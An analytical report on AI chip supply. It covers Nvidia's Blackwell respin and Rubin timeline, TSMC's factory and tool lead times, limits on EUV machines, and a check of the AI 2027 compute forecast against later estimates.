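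Other reports mostly agree. *Why the Blackwell delay?*, a forum thread that reproduces part of The Information's article, places the fault in a die that connects the two processors. TrendForce cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that engineers had solved a problem with unstable metal layers by July. The newspaper said Nvidia didn't need a new tape-out because the fault was in the wiring, which the factory adds last.

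Heise's *Nvidia cracks 30 billion US dollars, but admits Blackwell problems* repeated a different rumor, that the yield was below 10% because the transistors were too densely packed. The yield may have been that low, but the dates make this cause unlikely, because changing the transistors would have meant starting again with new wafers. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024) reports that Huang told analysts on August 28 that the mask change was complete and the chip's functions had stayed the same. Wafers started that day would normally have finished in late December and reached customers as chips around March, yet Nvidia had sold $11 billion of Blackwell by the end of January. The factory must have had many part-finished wafers that it could complete with the new masks. Nvidia therefore most likely replaced the masks for a few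 of the top layers and also had the bridges remade.

About four months passed between the discovery of the flaw and confirmation that the fix had worked. TSMC's engineers found the flaw some weeks before August, while preparing for mass production, and Nvidia had its new masks by the end of August. In November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the change had improved yields, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*.

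#### What the fault did to the ramp

The production delay was shorter because some of this work took place before mass production was due to begin. The Information reported that TSMC had moved mass production from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth. Several analysts told Fortune (2024) that Blackwell was at least a quarter late. Huang later said that the problem "probably cost us a couple of months", according to Moomoo. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reports that the delivery date of the main rack, which holds 72 processors, slipped from early November to January and then came forward to the first week of December.

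Patel and colleagues expected a larger effect on the number of chips than on the date of the first delivery. TSMC was already short of CoWoS-L capacity. It was building a new packaging plant and converting lines that made the older kind of CoWoS, so output would have risen unevenly even without the flaw. The Information also reported that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design of the racks several times because the racks overheated. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall the masks alone caused.

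The Next Platform put the resulting write-down at $908 million, mostly for failed Blackwell parts. That is over 20 times the price of a $40 million mask set, so Nvidia lost far more on unsellable chips than it could have spent on new masks.

The world lost less computing power than the missing Blackwells would have provided, because Nvidia sold more of its previous generation, Hopper. The Next Platform estimated that one Blackwell did the work of two Hoppers, so if Nvidia replaced each missing Blackwell with one Hopper, the world lost about half of the missing Blackwells' computing power. But some manufacturing capacity probably went unused. The Information reported that TSMC had cleared machines for Blackwell and would have to leave them idle until Nvidia fixed the flaw.

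### Rubin, and why the comparison is difficult

Rubin apparently needed no major correction. Outsiders knew well over a year ahead roughly when it would arrive. In April 2025, Dean expected in *Compute Forecast* (2025) that it would enter mass production in late 2026 and be the leading widely used AI chip in 2027. On Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on February 25, 2026, Kress said that the company had unveiled the Rubin platform's six new chips the month before, had shipped the first samples that week and would begin production shipments in the second half of the year. The first racks shipped in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevétel* (2026).

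Rubin therefore took five to eight months from first customer samples to production shipments, and Blackwell took three to nine months. Nvidia gives most of these dates only to the nearest quarter, which is too coarse to reveal a delay of two or three months.

Early sales don't show the damage to Blackwell either, because a new chip's share of revenue depends on when in the quarter it starts to ship and on how much of the older chip Nvidia can still sell. Blackwell made up about 31% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its first quarter on sale, and Rubin only about 19%, although Rubin's sales were much larger in dollars. The damage shows up only when we compare Blackwell with Nvidia's own plan.

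We also can't be sure that Rubin was trouble-free. Wong and colleagues write that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so Nvidia probably corrected at least some of Rubin's six new chips without telling anyone. All six had to work together, and Blackwell needed seven new chips to do the same. If each of seven chips has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all seven will be ready is only 21%.

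Correcting a chip after first silicon can take two years or more, as it did for two Intel processors. Ice Lake first powered on in December 2018, went through six revisions before its launch in April 2021 and reached volume later that year, according to SemiAnalysis. Intel revised Sapphire Rapids 11 times in about two years, though seven of these were small changes, such as from C0 to C1. Those revisions came every nine or ten weeks on average, which is less than the ordinary cycle time of one wafer, so Intel must have used hot lots, completed partly processed wafers it had held back, or worked on several versions at once. SemiAnalysis noted that Nvidia often needed less than a year, presumably also from first silicon to launch.

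### "Full production" and failures that stay private

In the winter of 2025–26, Rallies' brief news summary *Nvidia Accelerates Vera Rubin Chip Production and Projects China Sales Boost* reported that Rubin was in full production six months early. The first customers got samples in late February. Huang said in June that Rubin was in full production, and the first racks shipped in August at the earliest. These statements could all be true if "full production" refers to wafers, since a wafer started in January would normally become a finished chip in July. But anyone who took it to mean that customers were receiving chips would have been wrong by at least half a year.

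A chip in full production can still have serious faults. Nvidia had already described the N1X, its processor for personal computers, as in full production when another problem delayed it again, according to SemiAccurate's *Nvidia’s CPU dreams hit another delay* (2025), which relies on anonymous sources.

Companies have little reason to announce problems they can hide. Heise reports that Nvidia contradicted rumors of production problems in early August 2024, a few weeks before it confirmed the mask change. By then, the write-down may have forced Nvidia to disclose the problem. A correction that costs a few million dollars and fits within the slack in a schedule would probably never appear in public accounts.

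Some chips never reach the market. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that delays had ended chip projects at Meta and Microsoft. A table of finished chips omits such projects, so it makes chip development look faster and more reliable than it is. It also contains too few chips for an average to mean much.

### Adding up the stages

The public dates have many gaps, so the schedule below estimates how long an ordinary new AI chip should take. It assumes typical times for an advanced node: two weeks until the first wafers can start, 50 days for a hot lot, 120 days for production wafers and ten weeks from finished wafer to sale. It also assumes four weeks to package the samples, 18 weeks to debug and qualify them, and a six-month ramp. These last three vary a lot between companies.

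| Weeks after tape-out | No respin | Late fix to the top metal layers | Full respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First samples reach the lab | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Second samples reach the lab | — | — | 40 |
| Production wafers start | 31 | 31 | 50 |
| First good production wafers finish | 48 | 58 | 67 |
| First chips go on sale | 58 | 68 | 77 |
| Output nears its planned level | 84 | 94 | 103 |

Without a respin, the first chips go on sale after a little over 13 months, and output nears its planned level after 19. A repeat order would take only 27 weeks, with 17 for wafer processing and ten for the steps that follow. The other 31 weeks before the first sale are spent on masks, sample wafers, sample packaging and debugging. The ramp then takes another 26 weeks.

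In the full respin, engineers find a fault ten weeks after the samples arrive and take four weeks to correct the design. New masks, wafers and packaging take another 13 weeks, and the new samples need ten weeks of tests. The first sale comes 19 weeks late. The delay is shorter than the 27 weeks between the first and second samples because the engineers have already done much of the debugging when they find the fault.

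The middle column resembles what probably happened to Blackwell. Engineers notice a low yield when the first production wafers finish in week 48. The foundry holds the wafers behind them before the last ten layers. Finding and correcting the fault takes four weeks, and making the new masks takes two. The foundry then rushes a few of the held wafers through the remaining layers in a week and tests them for another week. Finishing the rest takes two more weeks. The total delay of ten weeks falls between Huang's "couple of months" and the three months or more reported in the press. The wafers that had already finished can't be repaired, which can lead to a large write-down.

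If engineers had found the same fault in the first samples, it might have caused no delay, because production wafers could have started on schedule with the unchanged transistor masks, and the corrected metal masks would have been ready long before the wafers needed them. But a fault that only lowers yield is easy to miss in a small batch of samples.

The stress tests and interposers don't lengthen this schedule because they overlap with debugging and wafer processing. Memory production has to start around week 23, eight weeks before the processor wafers. If the memory maker waited for finished processors, the first sale would come about half a year later. Server builders design boards and racks around the samples, so they also had to wait when Blackwell changed.

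The designer can save more time by taking the risk of starting production wafers in week 17, after only four weeks of tests. The first chips then go on sale in week 44, about ten months after tape-out. A company that expects to sell billions of dollars' worth of chips each month may well find the risk worthwhile. Wong and colleagues say that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars.

### What can still change after tape-out

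Blackwell shows that designers can still change the upper metal layers when production wafers are already in the factory. Some problems can be fixed without changing the silicon. According to SemiAccurate, Nvidia fixed the first major problem with the N1X this way, and the launch date then moved back to early 2026, where it stayed until the next problem appeared.

Software can also make a finished chip much more useful. Kress said in February 2026 that software improvements had made Nvidia's GB200 racks up to five times as fast within four months. That is the company's best case, so most tasks presumably gained less. Still, for some work, new software for an existing chip can bring a larger gain than the next chip would.

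The designer can set clock speeds and power limits after measuring real chips. Patel and colleagues described a stopgap product, the B200A, which Nvidia planned in 700-watt and 1,000-watt versions. It used a single processor die with four memory stacks, so TSMC could package it with an older type of CoWoS that was easier to get. Nvidia also planned to use this die in a version of Blackwell for China. A designer can therefore turn one die into several products and choose between them according to which parts are scarce.

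The processor die fixes the type of memory connection and the number of stacks it can use, but not their height. Stacks chosen late can still miss the first shipments, as with the shorter HBM4 stacks that Nvidia reportedly asked for in August 2026.

Servers are quicker to redesign than chips. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia was trying to release an air-cooled rack within six months of starting its design. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia reworked the supply chain and stopped supplying the whole main circuit board when it moved from the GB200 to the GB300. A six-month redesign can still delay a finished processor if the rack has a fault, and Blackwell's racks needed repeated changes while the chip was going into production.

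### A new chip every year

Nvidia takes several years to develop each AI chip, but it works on several at once and so releases a new or improved one about once a year. By Little's law, if a chip takes four years from first plans to volume, Nvidia has about four in progress at any time at that rate of release.

Public dates show that Nvidia's chip generations overlap. Patel and colleagues described Blackwell Ultra, with more memory and up to 50% more computing power, in August 2024, before the original Blackwell was on sale. In early 2025, Huang confirmed that Blackwell Ultra would arrive in the second half of that year. Its production was still ramping up in February 2026, when Nvidia shipped its first Rubin samples. In October 2026, as the first Rubin racks were reaching customers, memory makers were preparing stacks for Rubin Ultra.

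The yearly releases also differ in how much of their design is new. Blackwell Ultra is an improved version of Blackwell, so its engineers could reuse most of the architecture and much of what they had learned about packaging. A completely new platform comes about every two years.

A new idea can therefore take much longer than a year to reach customers, even when a company releases a chip every year. Suppose each project takes four years and settles its architecture at the start. An idea that comes just after one project has started must wait nearly a year for the next project to start, then another four years for the chip. Changes that can be made at a later stage, such as a different memory stack or a faster clock, reach customers much sooner.

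Running projects in parallel is expensive, and Nvidia's research budget is close to $20 billion a year. Parallel projects also depend on each other. Wong and colleagues say that companies set strict deadlines so that engineers can move on to the next chip. If a respin keeps them on the old one, the next chip may start late unless the company can afford a second team.

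## Company statements and supply data: how long new capacity takes

A company that develops several chips at once also needs factory capacity for each of them, and in 2026 TSMC didn't have enough. When an analyst asked in April how long the shortage would last, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build. In July he gave a figure of more than five years, which also includes the time needed to develop the manufacturing process.

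### What TSMC's figures measure

Wei gave the first of these figures in January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Statement in 2026 | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | At least 2–3 years | Customer starts working with TSMC | Presumably production |
| April | 2–3 years | Start of a new factory | Factory built |
| April | Another 1–2 years | Factory built | Factory ramped up |
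| July | More than 5 years | Start of process development | High-volume production |
| July, for A14 | 5–7 years | Start of process development | High-volume production |

The January figure measures how early customers now come to TSMC. They spend that time choosing a node and fitting a design to it while TSMC plans the capacity, so adding these years to the building time would be a mistake.

The April figures cover consecutive periods, so they add up to three to five years for a process that already works. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the same range for a new factory.

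The July figures cover process development, product design, capacity and ramp, which overlap. 张 reports that TSMC was already preparing capacity for A14 by October 2026, although risk production won't start until 2027. If A14 reaches high volume in 2029, a year after its planned start of volume production, a timeline of five to seven years would mean that development began between 2022 and 2024.

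Wei had a commercial reason to stress these lead times. He gave the figure of one to two years for the ramp when an analyst asked about a would-be competitor, and he repeated the five-year figure on TSMC's July call when another asked about Samsung and Intel. He said changing foundries was not like "buying milk from 7-Eleven". But Samsung and Intel already have a process, so a customer who moves to them needs a new design and a place on their production lines, which may take two or three years. The five-year figure is a better guide for a company entering the industry from nothing.

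### From bare land to full output

A new factory needs land, permits, water and a lot of electricity before construction can start. In January 2026, TSMC was building its third factory in Arizona while applying for permits for the fourth. Builders then put up the shell, on foundations that protect the machines from vibration. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, TSMC used to build four or five factories at a time, is now working on 18 or 19, and has trouble finding enough skilled construction workers.

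Inside the shell, contractors build the clean room, where filters keep dust out of the air and pipes bring in gases, chemicals and very pure water. The machines, which the industry calls tools, come from many suppliers. The largest arrive in pieces, and the suppliers' engineers reassemble, connect and align them on site.

Engineers then qualify the factory. They run test wafers until each machine gives the same results as its counterparts in older factories. They also have to send complete wafers through the whole line, which takes three to four months at normal speed, and customers may want to test the resulting chips themselves. After that, output rises as more machines arrive and yields improve.

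On TSMC's current schedule, its second Arizona factory will start volume production at least 17 months after the building was finished. The building was complete by mid-January 2026. TSMC planned to install tools during that year and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

Because construction and tool delivery can overlap, the start of volume production depends on whichever finishes later:

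start of production = max(*B*, *O* + *D*) + *Q*

Here *B* is the month when the building is ready, *O* the month when the company orders its tools, *D* the delivery time and *Q* the time for installation and qualification. Suppose the building takes 24 months, the company orders tools in month 3, delivery takes 18 months, and installation and qualification take nine. The tools arrive in month 21, three months before the building is ready, and production starts in month 33. If the company orders the tools in month 12 instead, they arrive in month 30 and production starts in month 39, even if the building is finished half a year sooner.

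### TSMC's shortage of tools

TSMC described its tool supply less favorably in June 2026 than in April. On the company's April call, Wei said it was "very happy" with its suppliers' support. In early June, he listed equipment among the bottlenecks, along with power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). That week he also said that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

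Six weeks later, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company planned well ahead with its suppliers and did "not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans".

By then TSMC needed far more tools than it had expected. Cliff Hou, a senior executive, said in September that the requirement had reached 1.9 times the late-2025 estimate by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Reports of the same talk disagree about the first quarter. Tom's Hardware gives 1.5 times the estimate, and 박 gives 1.25. In October, Wendell Huang acknowledged that tools were in short supply.

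Wei complained about TSMC's suppliers on December 4, at a ceremony for the company's fifth Arizona factory. He said TSMC had invited them "because they did not give us enough tools" and singled out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). *'They did not give us enough tools'* (Edser, 2026) also quotes him as saying the suppliers "continue to be short of delivery".

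Wei was joking, but he also had something to gain, because his customers wanted more wafers and he was telling them to press the toolmakers instead. President Trump was in Arizona that day to promote TSMC's expansion, according to the Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026), so it was also a good occasion to pressure suppliers in public.

Still, the shortage seems real. TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 investment budget by 15%, from $54 billion in January to $62 billion in July, although its tool requirement had grown by 90%. Some of the budget pays for buildings, and the additional tools may be cheaper than average. But the gap would also make sense if TSMC will receive and pay for many of the tools after 2026. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 investment average $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion.

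The July statement could be true in a narrow sense, because a plan that includes only the tools suppliers have promised has no bottleneck, even if TSMC would build more with more tools. Investors who took the statement to mean that tools were plentiful would have been misled, and Wei's remarks in June should have made them cautious.

### Will EUV machines become the ceiling?

ASML would be the hardest supplier to replace because no other company makes EUV machines. It sold 44 in 2024, before the worst of the present shortage. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. In October, Reuters reported that ASML was trying to assemble its machines faster. ASML still expects to fall short of demand through 2028, according to TechSpot.

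Even if ASML ships the first additional machines in January 2028, that will be almost a year and a half after the announcement. If installation and qualification take nine months, as in the example above, the machines would start adding to chip production in the autumn of 2028. ASML can't easily go faster alone, because it depends on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

The case for EUV as the eventual limit rests on simple arithmetic:

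wafers per month = *M* × *h* / *e*

*M* is the number of EUV machines, *h* is the number of exposures each machine makes in a month, and *e* is the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs. If a machine averages 100 exposures an hour, including downtime, it makes 73,000 a month. At 20 exposures per wafer, one machine can process 3,650 wafers a month. Processing a million wafers a month would take 274 machines, more than six years of ASML's output at the 2024 rate.

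EUV capacity also grows slowly because a year's deliveries are small compared with the machines already in use. If chipmakers had 400 machines and ASML delivered 80 a year, capacity would grow by 20% in the first year. Doubling deliveries would raise that growth to only 40%.

AI companies haven't reached this limit, because they can still take wafers from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, so they could use about eight times as many without any increase in total output. If their use doubled every year, it would reach 96% of the 2025 total in 2028.

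This probably overstates how much room they have, since phone and laptop makers won't give up all their wafers. The shift has already begun. High-performance computing, which includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, grew from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones' share fell from 32% to 21%.

Chipmakers can raise the ceiling without more EUV machines in several ways. In the example, upgrades that raised each machine from 100 to 120 exposures an hour would add as much capacity as a year of deliveries. Chipmakers could also print some layers with several passes on older machines, though this would add steps and lengthen the cycle time. Better designs can also get more computing power from each wafer, which matters more to an AI company than the number of wafers.

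ASML's newest type of EUV machine, called High-NA, prints finer features. It is unlikely to ease TSMC's capacity constraints this decade, because TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until 2030.

It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that EUV supply will limit AI chip production from about 2028 to 2030. Wei's complaint in December wasn't limited to EUV. Production lines also need machines that deposit and etch films, which Applied Materials and Lam Research make. Published data don't show which type of tool is delaying the most factories.

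### Memory makers need new factories too

Memory, the main bottleneck at the end of 2025, is still scarce. In July 2026, the industry association SEMI warned the US government that interfering with memory prices or production could worsen a historic shortage (Wang, 2026, *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*). SEMI represents companies that profit from high prices, so it has an interest in opposing price controls. Its warning was about memory in general, not HBM specifically.

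Prices are better evidence of a shortage. On the July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with 68% at TSMC. Such margins give memory makers the money and a strong reason to expand. But like TSMC, they have to build clean rooms and wait for tools, many of which they buy from the same suppliers.

Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers. A memory maker that relies on those dies can't turn a new DRAM factory into more HBM unless TSMC also allocates wafers for the base dies.

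### The queue for 3-nanometer wafers

Customers wait more than a year for 3-nanometer wafers, mostly for a production slot. If the total is 13 months and processing takes four, more capacity or another customer's canceled order can shorten only the nine months before processing starts.

The shortage exists partly because TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, then moves on to the next node. In April it abandoned that practice for the 3-nanometer node and announced a plan for three more factories. Customers have few alternatives in the meantime. A commentator on SemiWiki wrote that no other foundry competes with this node.

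It is hard to tell how much of the queue is real demand, because customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Wei said he believed each of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks whether customers' data centers are ready, so that its chips don't end up in storage. If customers have ordered too much, the queue could shrink well before the new factories open.

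#### Converting 5-nanometer lines

TSMC can make more 3-nanometer wafers without waiting for new buildings. Many of its 5-nanometer tools can do 3-nanometer work, so it has been converting some of its lines in Taiwan to 3-nanometer production. It also moves work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines when one has spare capacity.

These measures seem to have helped a lot. The 3-nanometer node brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when TSMC's total revenue was $33.7 billion, and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, when total revenue was $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometer sales grew by about 63% in nine months. None of the three new factories had opened yet, so the growth must have come from existing ones. Higher prices and fuller use of the lines may explain part of it, and TSMC's accounts don't show how much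 conversion contributed.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, among others, are made on the 5-nanometer process family, so converting a 5-nanometer line to 3-nanometer production may only replace older AI chips with newer ones. That still raises total computing power if a wafer of the newer chips can do more work than a wafer of the older ones. But conversion adds no EUV machines, and a 3-nanometer wafer may need more EUV exposures than the wafer it replaces.

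#### Empty buildings, faster tools and outside packaging

TSMC also plans to wind down two old factories that process small wafers and use the space to support its most advanced products. Reusing the buildings saves much of the construction time, but they may need new clean rooms, and TSMC still has to get the tools.

Raising the output of existing tools is quicker still. If TSMC's factories made a million advanced wafers a month, a 3% improvement would add 30,000, about as many as a good-sized new factory makes. TSMC says it is raising the output of existing tools at all its sites but gives no figures. The gains are limited because waiting times rise steeply as a factory gets close to full capacity.

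Packaging is easier to move to another supplier. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because he said outside packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers. Outside packaging helps customers only if they already have wafers and memory waiting to be packaged.

### Terafab

The most ambitious attempt to get around the queue is Terafab, a chip factory project that Elon Musk announced in early 2026, partly to supply Tesla. *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Terafab to need as much equipment as factories making millions of wafers a month. ASML would benefit from such an order, and Terafab is an ambition rather than a construction plan. By the arithmetic above, even one million wafers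 a month would require more EUV machines than ASML can build in several years.

Wei replied in April that there are "no shortcuts". By his estimate of three to five years, a factory started that spring would finish ramping up between 2029 and 2031. Wei had an incentive to sound discouraging, because he was talking about a possible competitor that was also a customer. But his estimate is roughly consistent with TSMC's own schedules and with the experience of Rapidus, which licensed its process from IBM and still expects to need at least four years from groundbreaking to mass production.

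Musk's companies might be able to put up a building for Terafab faster than TSMC could. That would save little time if the tools arrived after the building was ready, and Terafab would have to order them from the same toolmakers as everyone else. It would also need a working manufacturing process and people who know how to run it.

By October, TSMC was in talks about using Terafab's capacity, Wei told analysts. He said various arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the factory. He also said that TSMC was considering Texas for further expansion.

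Such a deal could save Terafab years of process development and give TSMC another building. It wouldn't add any chipmaking tools unless Terafab had already reserved some. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who saw the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power. By offering to run the factory, TSMC could keep Musk as a customer and avoid a new competitor.

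### Dates that will test these estimates

TSMC has given dates for several 3-nanometer factories, so readers can check its claims. The table shows when each factory should start volume production.

| Factory | Earlier plan in 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
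| Another new factory in Tainan | — | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |

The time from announcement to production is not a fair measure of how long a factory takes, so the shorter intervals among these dates don't necessarily contradict Wei's two to three years. TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory in October 2026, only 14 to 20 months before it should start volume production. The other Tainan factory had even less time between its announcement in April and its planned start. TSMC had probably done much of the preparation before it told investors, perhaps including some of the construction. Both factories are also at a site where it already has factories, staff and suppliers.

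TSMC has brought the Arizona factory forward by a few months at most, because the third quarter was already part of the second half of the year. It was already installing tools there in October, so starting production on time would show that TSMC could equip a finished building in under two years, but would tell us little about the later tool shortage.

The additional Tainan factory is a better test of that. TSMC presumably ordered many of its tools after its requirements jumped, when the suppliers were already behind. If the factory opens by mid-2028, either the suppliers caught up or TSMC gave it priority. TSMC could also meet the date by taking tools meant for another site, so it matters whether other factories are delayed at the same time.

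Dates for the rest of the expansion are much vaguer. In July, Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and expected the new money to pay for at least four more factories. When analysts asked for a schedule, he said it would depend on the market and customer demand. The number of factories under construction is also unclear. 张's transcript of the October call gives nearly 20, which fits the 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, but 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives nearly 25.

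Spending on tools gives a better idea of when capacity will arrive. SEMI expects US spending on equipment for 300-millimeter wafer factories to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029 (이, 2026, *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*). If that is right, US factories will receive many of their tools toward the end of the decade, and the chips will come later.

A factory that starts volume production on time may still make few chips at first. TSMC started volume production on its 2-nanometer node in late 2025 and expects the node's yearly capacity to more than double in 2027. If output at the additional Tainan factory grows at a similar pace, most of the extra AI chips it makes possible will reach customers in 2029 or later.

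## Forecasting models: what the delays imply for total compute

A factory that reaches high volume in 2029 matters to an AI developer mostly because it adds to the world's supply of computing power. Forecasters often measure that supply in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. A chip that can do twice as much arithmetic per second counts as two.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

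In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In Dean's compute forecast for the scenario, the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean gets this rate by multiplying two others. The first is the growth in chip efficiency, or computing power per unit of chip area, which had historically improved by 1.35 times a year. As a check, Dean estimated that Nvidia's Rubin would have six times the computing power of an H100 from 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, about the same as 1.35³. The second is the growth in the total area of AI chips made, which Dean put at 1.65 times a year, so the product is 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23.

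| Year | Chip area made (H100-sized chips) | Efficiency (H100 = 1) | Output (H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

The figure of 1.65 comes from packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Dean expected to be the scarcest inputs. TSMC had announced plans to expand its advanced packaging capacity by 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean expected it to beat those plans and double its capacity each year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make. SK Hynix projected that demand for its memory would grow by 1.6 times a year, and the same two adjustments gave the same result.

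Dean thought wafer supply was "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer output in 2023, and some of those lines had reportedly run at as little as 70% of capacity. After 2027, Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same efficiency gains, computing power would still grow about 1.7-fold a year.

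AI greatly speeds up AI research in the scenario, but Dean expected this to raise the efficiency of the average chip made in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. For 25 million H100-sized chips, that adds 5 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to 60 million. Dean's reasons were that efficiency gains were getting harder to find and that AI companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere. Dean expected hardware invented in mid or late 2027 to be in wide use in 2028. Even that looks early, since an ordinary chip that tapes out in September 2027 would approach its planned output in the spring of 2029.

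### Fixed but growing

Suppose a company tapes out a new AI chip today and needs 18 months to make it in large numbers. Nearly all the AI chips installed in the meantime will use existing designs. But at Dean's rate of 2.25 times a year, the world's stock will still grow 3.4-fold (2.25^1.5) in those 18 months. If the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents today, it will be about 68 million when the new chip reaches volume.

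This growth comes partly from factories making more of the chips already on sale, and partly from designs that taped out earlier and are now ramping up to volume production. By the end of the 18 months, 70% of the world's AI computing power is less than 18 months old, but hardly any of it comes from the new chip. At the slower rate of 1.7 times a year that Dean expected after 2027, total computing power would still more than double over the same period.

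The quantities are less settled than the designs. A repeat order takes about six months, so buyers can still change how many chips will exist at month 18 until about month 12, but only if there are spare wafers, memory and packaging capacity.

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It put overall progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, but described compute growth as "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run.

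Outside estimates agree, and for 2026 they are above the forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in use by then if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. The best figures for individual developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

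| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in use |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1 times | About 3 times |
| Leading developer's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
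| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

The data aren't precise enough to confirm such a close match for the total stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two, which is too wide to tell 18 million from 20 million.

There is no total for the end of 2026 yet, but Epoch AI has published growth rates. In October, it reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 52 million at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's 40 million. Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, as many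 as Dean estimated for the whole world in 2023.

If the stock reaches 52 million this year, it needs to grow only 1.9 times in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million. That would take 48 million new H100-equivalents, about 50% more than the 32 million implied for 2026. Epoch AI found some signs that growth is already slowing, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, which had no recorded sales in the data.

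Dean's forecast was too low partly because packaging grew faster than expected. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of about 37,500 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity in 2025 was double that in 2024. Dean assumed the same growth but then divided by 1.2 to account for harder packaging, a deduction that seems to have been unnecessary that year. The same analysts expected about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so average capacity would grow only 1.6 times from 2025 to 2026.

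### The wafer shortage that Dean didn't expect

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI, less than a year after Dean called a wafer bottleneck very unlikely. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 of these wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). That was about a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's shipments in late 2025, but it still didn't meet demand.

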